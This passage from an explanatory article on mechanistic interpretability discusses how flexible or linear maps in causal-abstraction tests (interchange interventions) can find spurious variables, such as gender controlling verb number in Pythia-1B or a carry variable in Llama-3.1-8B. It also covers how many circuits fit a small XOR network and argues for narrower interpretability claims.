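Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such maps, using neural networks that can be run backwards. One task was the two-pair equality task described earlier, with random vectors as objects. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which suggests that the equality of each pair is no longer a separate variable there. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated which layers contain the variable. The most flexible map reached over 80% IIA even on a network with random weights.

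They repeated the test on Pythia models completing sentences with one of two names. The algorithm had a single variable for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. For the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task at around step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps followed the model's performance more closely. The results on untrained models are experimental and don't follow from the theorem, because those models fail its fifth assumption.

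An untrained network is a useful control because it has no learned algorithm to find. Its random layers still preserve a lot of information about the input, which the search can use as it would in a trained network. The IIA on the untrained network therefore shows how much the map can achieve by itself. If that IIA is 100%, the same score after training is not evidence that the network has learned the algorithm.

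The untrained network is an imperfect control. The maps did worse on the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the name task, than on untrained ones. Sutter, Minder and colleagues suspect that long training makes the states of such small models too similar for the map to extract the information it needs. The score on an untrained network can therefore be higher than the same search could achieve by itself in a trained one. A low score on the untrained network also doesn't prove that a match in the trained one is genuine, because training may create new directions that the search can use to produce a false match.

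Flexible maps don't always succeed in practice either. In another algorithm for the equality task, one variable stored the first object, and all the maps stayed near 50%. Further experiments suggested that the information was present but the map was too small to use it.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Rival explanations also exist without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network run with the rest removed. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit's neurons could be labeled as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 536 ways that fit the neurons' activity.

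They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. They found 159 perfect matches (an IIA of 1), with some for each algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can exist between the same pair of causal models.

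The median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and the median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, presumably because the network had less unused capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

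Many of these circuits presumably differ only by a neuron or connection that hardly matters, so the counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. The more troubling result is that two different algorithms fit the same network perfectly. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may not represent language models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

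These results concern agreement with the output, labels for neurons and matches with whole algorithms. In a read test of a single edge, by contrast, the network determines how the downstream node changes once the researcher has fixed the two nodes and the intervention, so two graphs that predict different changes can't both be right. Ambiguity arises when researchers choose the nodes, name them, and decide which edges are enough to explain the behaviour.

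Some researchers may not mind having several valid explanations. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe a system differently but make the same predictions. Such explanations are enough for forecasting a model's outputs, but not for learning which intermediate steps it took.

### Restricting the map

One reply to the lookup-table argument is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to store a table of answers. This restriction is reasonable if networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation of a causal variable, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences.

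Even linear maps can appear to reveal variables that a model does not have. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for a variable that no competent English model should have, one that makes the verb singular or plural depending on the subject's gender. Under this rule, "the man next to the counter" would continue with "is", and "the woman next to the counter" with "are".

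A two-coordinate example shows how a linear map can find this variable. The first coordinate is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". The second determines the verb, which becomes plural if the coordinate rises above 0. It is −3 for both sentences because both subjects are singular, so the two states are (−1, −3) and (1, −3).

A transplant along a single direction measures the difference between the states and writes it back along the same direction. Here it can raise the second coordinate by at most 1, so the verb stays singular. An invertible linear map can read one direction and write along another. Take

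$$\phi(h) = (h_1,\; h_2 - 3h_1).$$

The map $\phi$ takes the base state (−1, −3) to (−1, 0). Copying the first coordinate from the "woman" sentence gives (1, 0), and applying $\phi^{-1}$ gives (1, 3). The verb is now plural, although gender has no effect on the verb in the model.

The model uses the second coordinate all the time, unlike the dormant direction that Makelov and colleagues describe. The altered state (1, 3) is also natural, since it is the state for "women", so checking whether the transplant produces unnatural states would miss the problem. Transplanting the whole state would reveal the problem, because the "woman" state leaves the verb singular.

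In the language model Pythia-1B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map by combining the usual rotation with a linear map on just two coordinates. The combined map made gender control the verb in sentences that weren't used in the search. Rotations alone had a weaker effect. The theory also covers rotations, but under stricter conditions.

The second example is more plausible than the idea that gender determines a verb's number in English. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one from the units to the tens. A researcher might expect Llama-3.1-8B to have a variable for this carry, and an interpretability benchmark had proposed one. Copying the variable's value from "18 plus 11", where nothing is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but the slightly more flexible map found it.

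Further checks suggested that the model doesn't use what the map had found. Within the two coordinates, the direction that separated the prompts was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. The two directions weren't perpendicular for a genuine variable, the subject's number in ordinary verb agreement. Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. This test isn't conclusive by itself, since other components may have compensated. The same information about carrying could also be linked to changes other than 10, which make no arithmetical sense.

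### New inputs and narrower claims

Testing a map on new inputs can expose memorised answers. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. It had learned something about the particular names instead of a general variable for their order. The result depends on how different the new inputs are, since the same kind of map had done well on new sentences when the names could overlap.

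Testing on held-out inputs doesn't expose false variables of the kind that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found. The link between gender and the verb works on new sentences because both directions are real, stable features of the model, though the connection between them is false. A test on new inputs rules out a lookup table that fits only the training examples, but not a general rule that the map has added.

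Another response is to claim less. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state the quantity they want to know, the interventions they used to measure it, and the explanations those interventions can't distinguish. They observe that a successful transplant shows that changing one part of a model is sufficient to change its behaviour, but not that the part is necessary or that no other part would work as well.

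A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers classed about half as claims that readers could take to mean more than the method supports. The classification relied partly on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely, so the figure measures how papers word their claims more than how often the claims are wrong.

Joshi and colleagues also think that claims about what would have happened on a particular prompt are largely unverifiable. This seems too pessimistic for edges, because an experimenter can rerun a network on exactly the same prompt with one change, which is impossible with a patient in a medical trial. This leaves open which other parts of the network to hold fixed, but the experimenter can specify them.

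Applied to the Dallas graph, their advice narrows "the model uses Texas to find Austin" to the claim that removing a "Texas" feature on this prompt, with attention weights fixed, lowers the input to an "Austin" feature by 3. If the input falls by that much, the result rules out every graph that predicts a different fall. The graphs that remain include one that adds an interaction between the Texas feature and another feature, provided the interaction vanishes when only the Texas feature changes.
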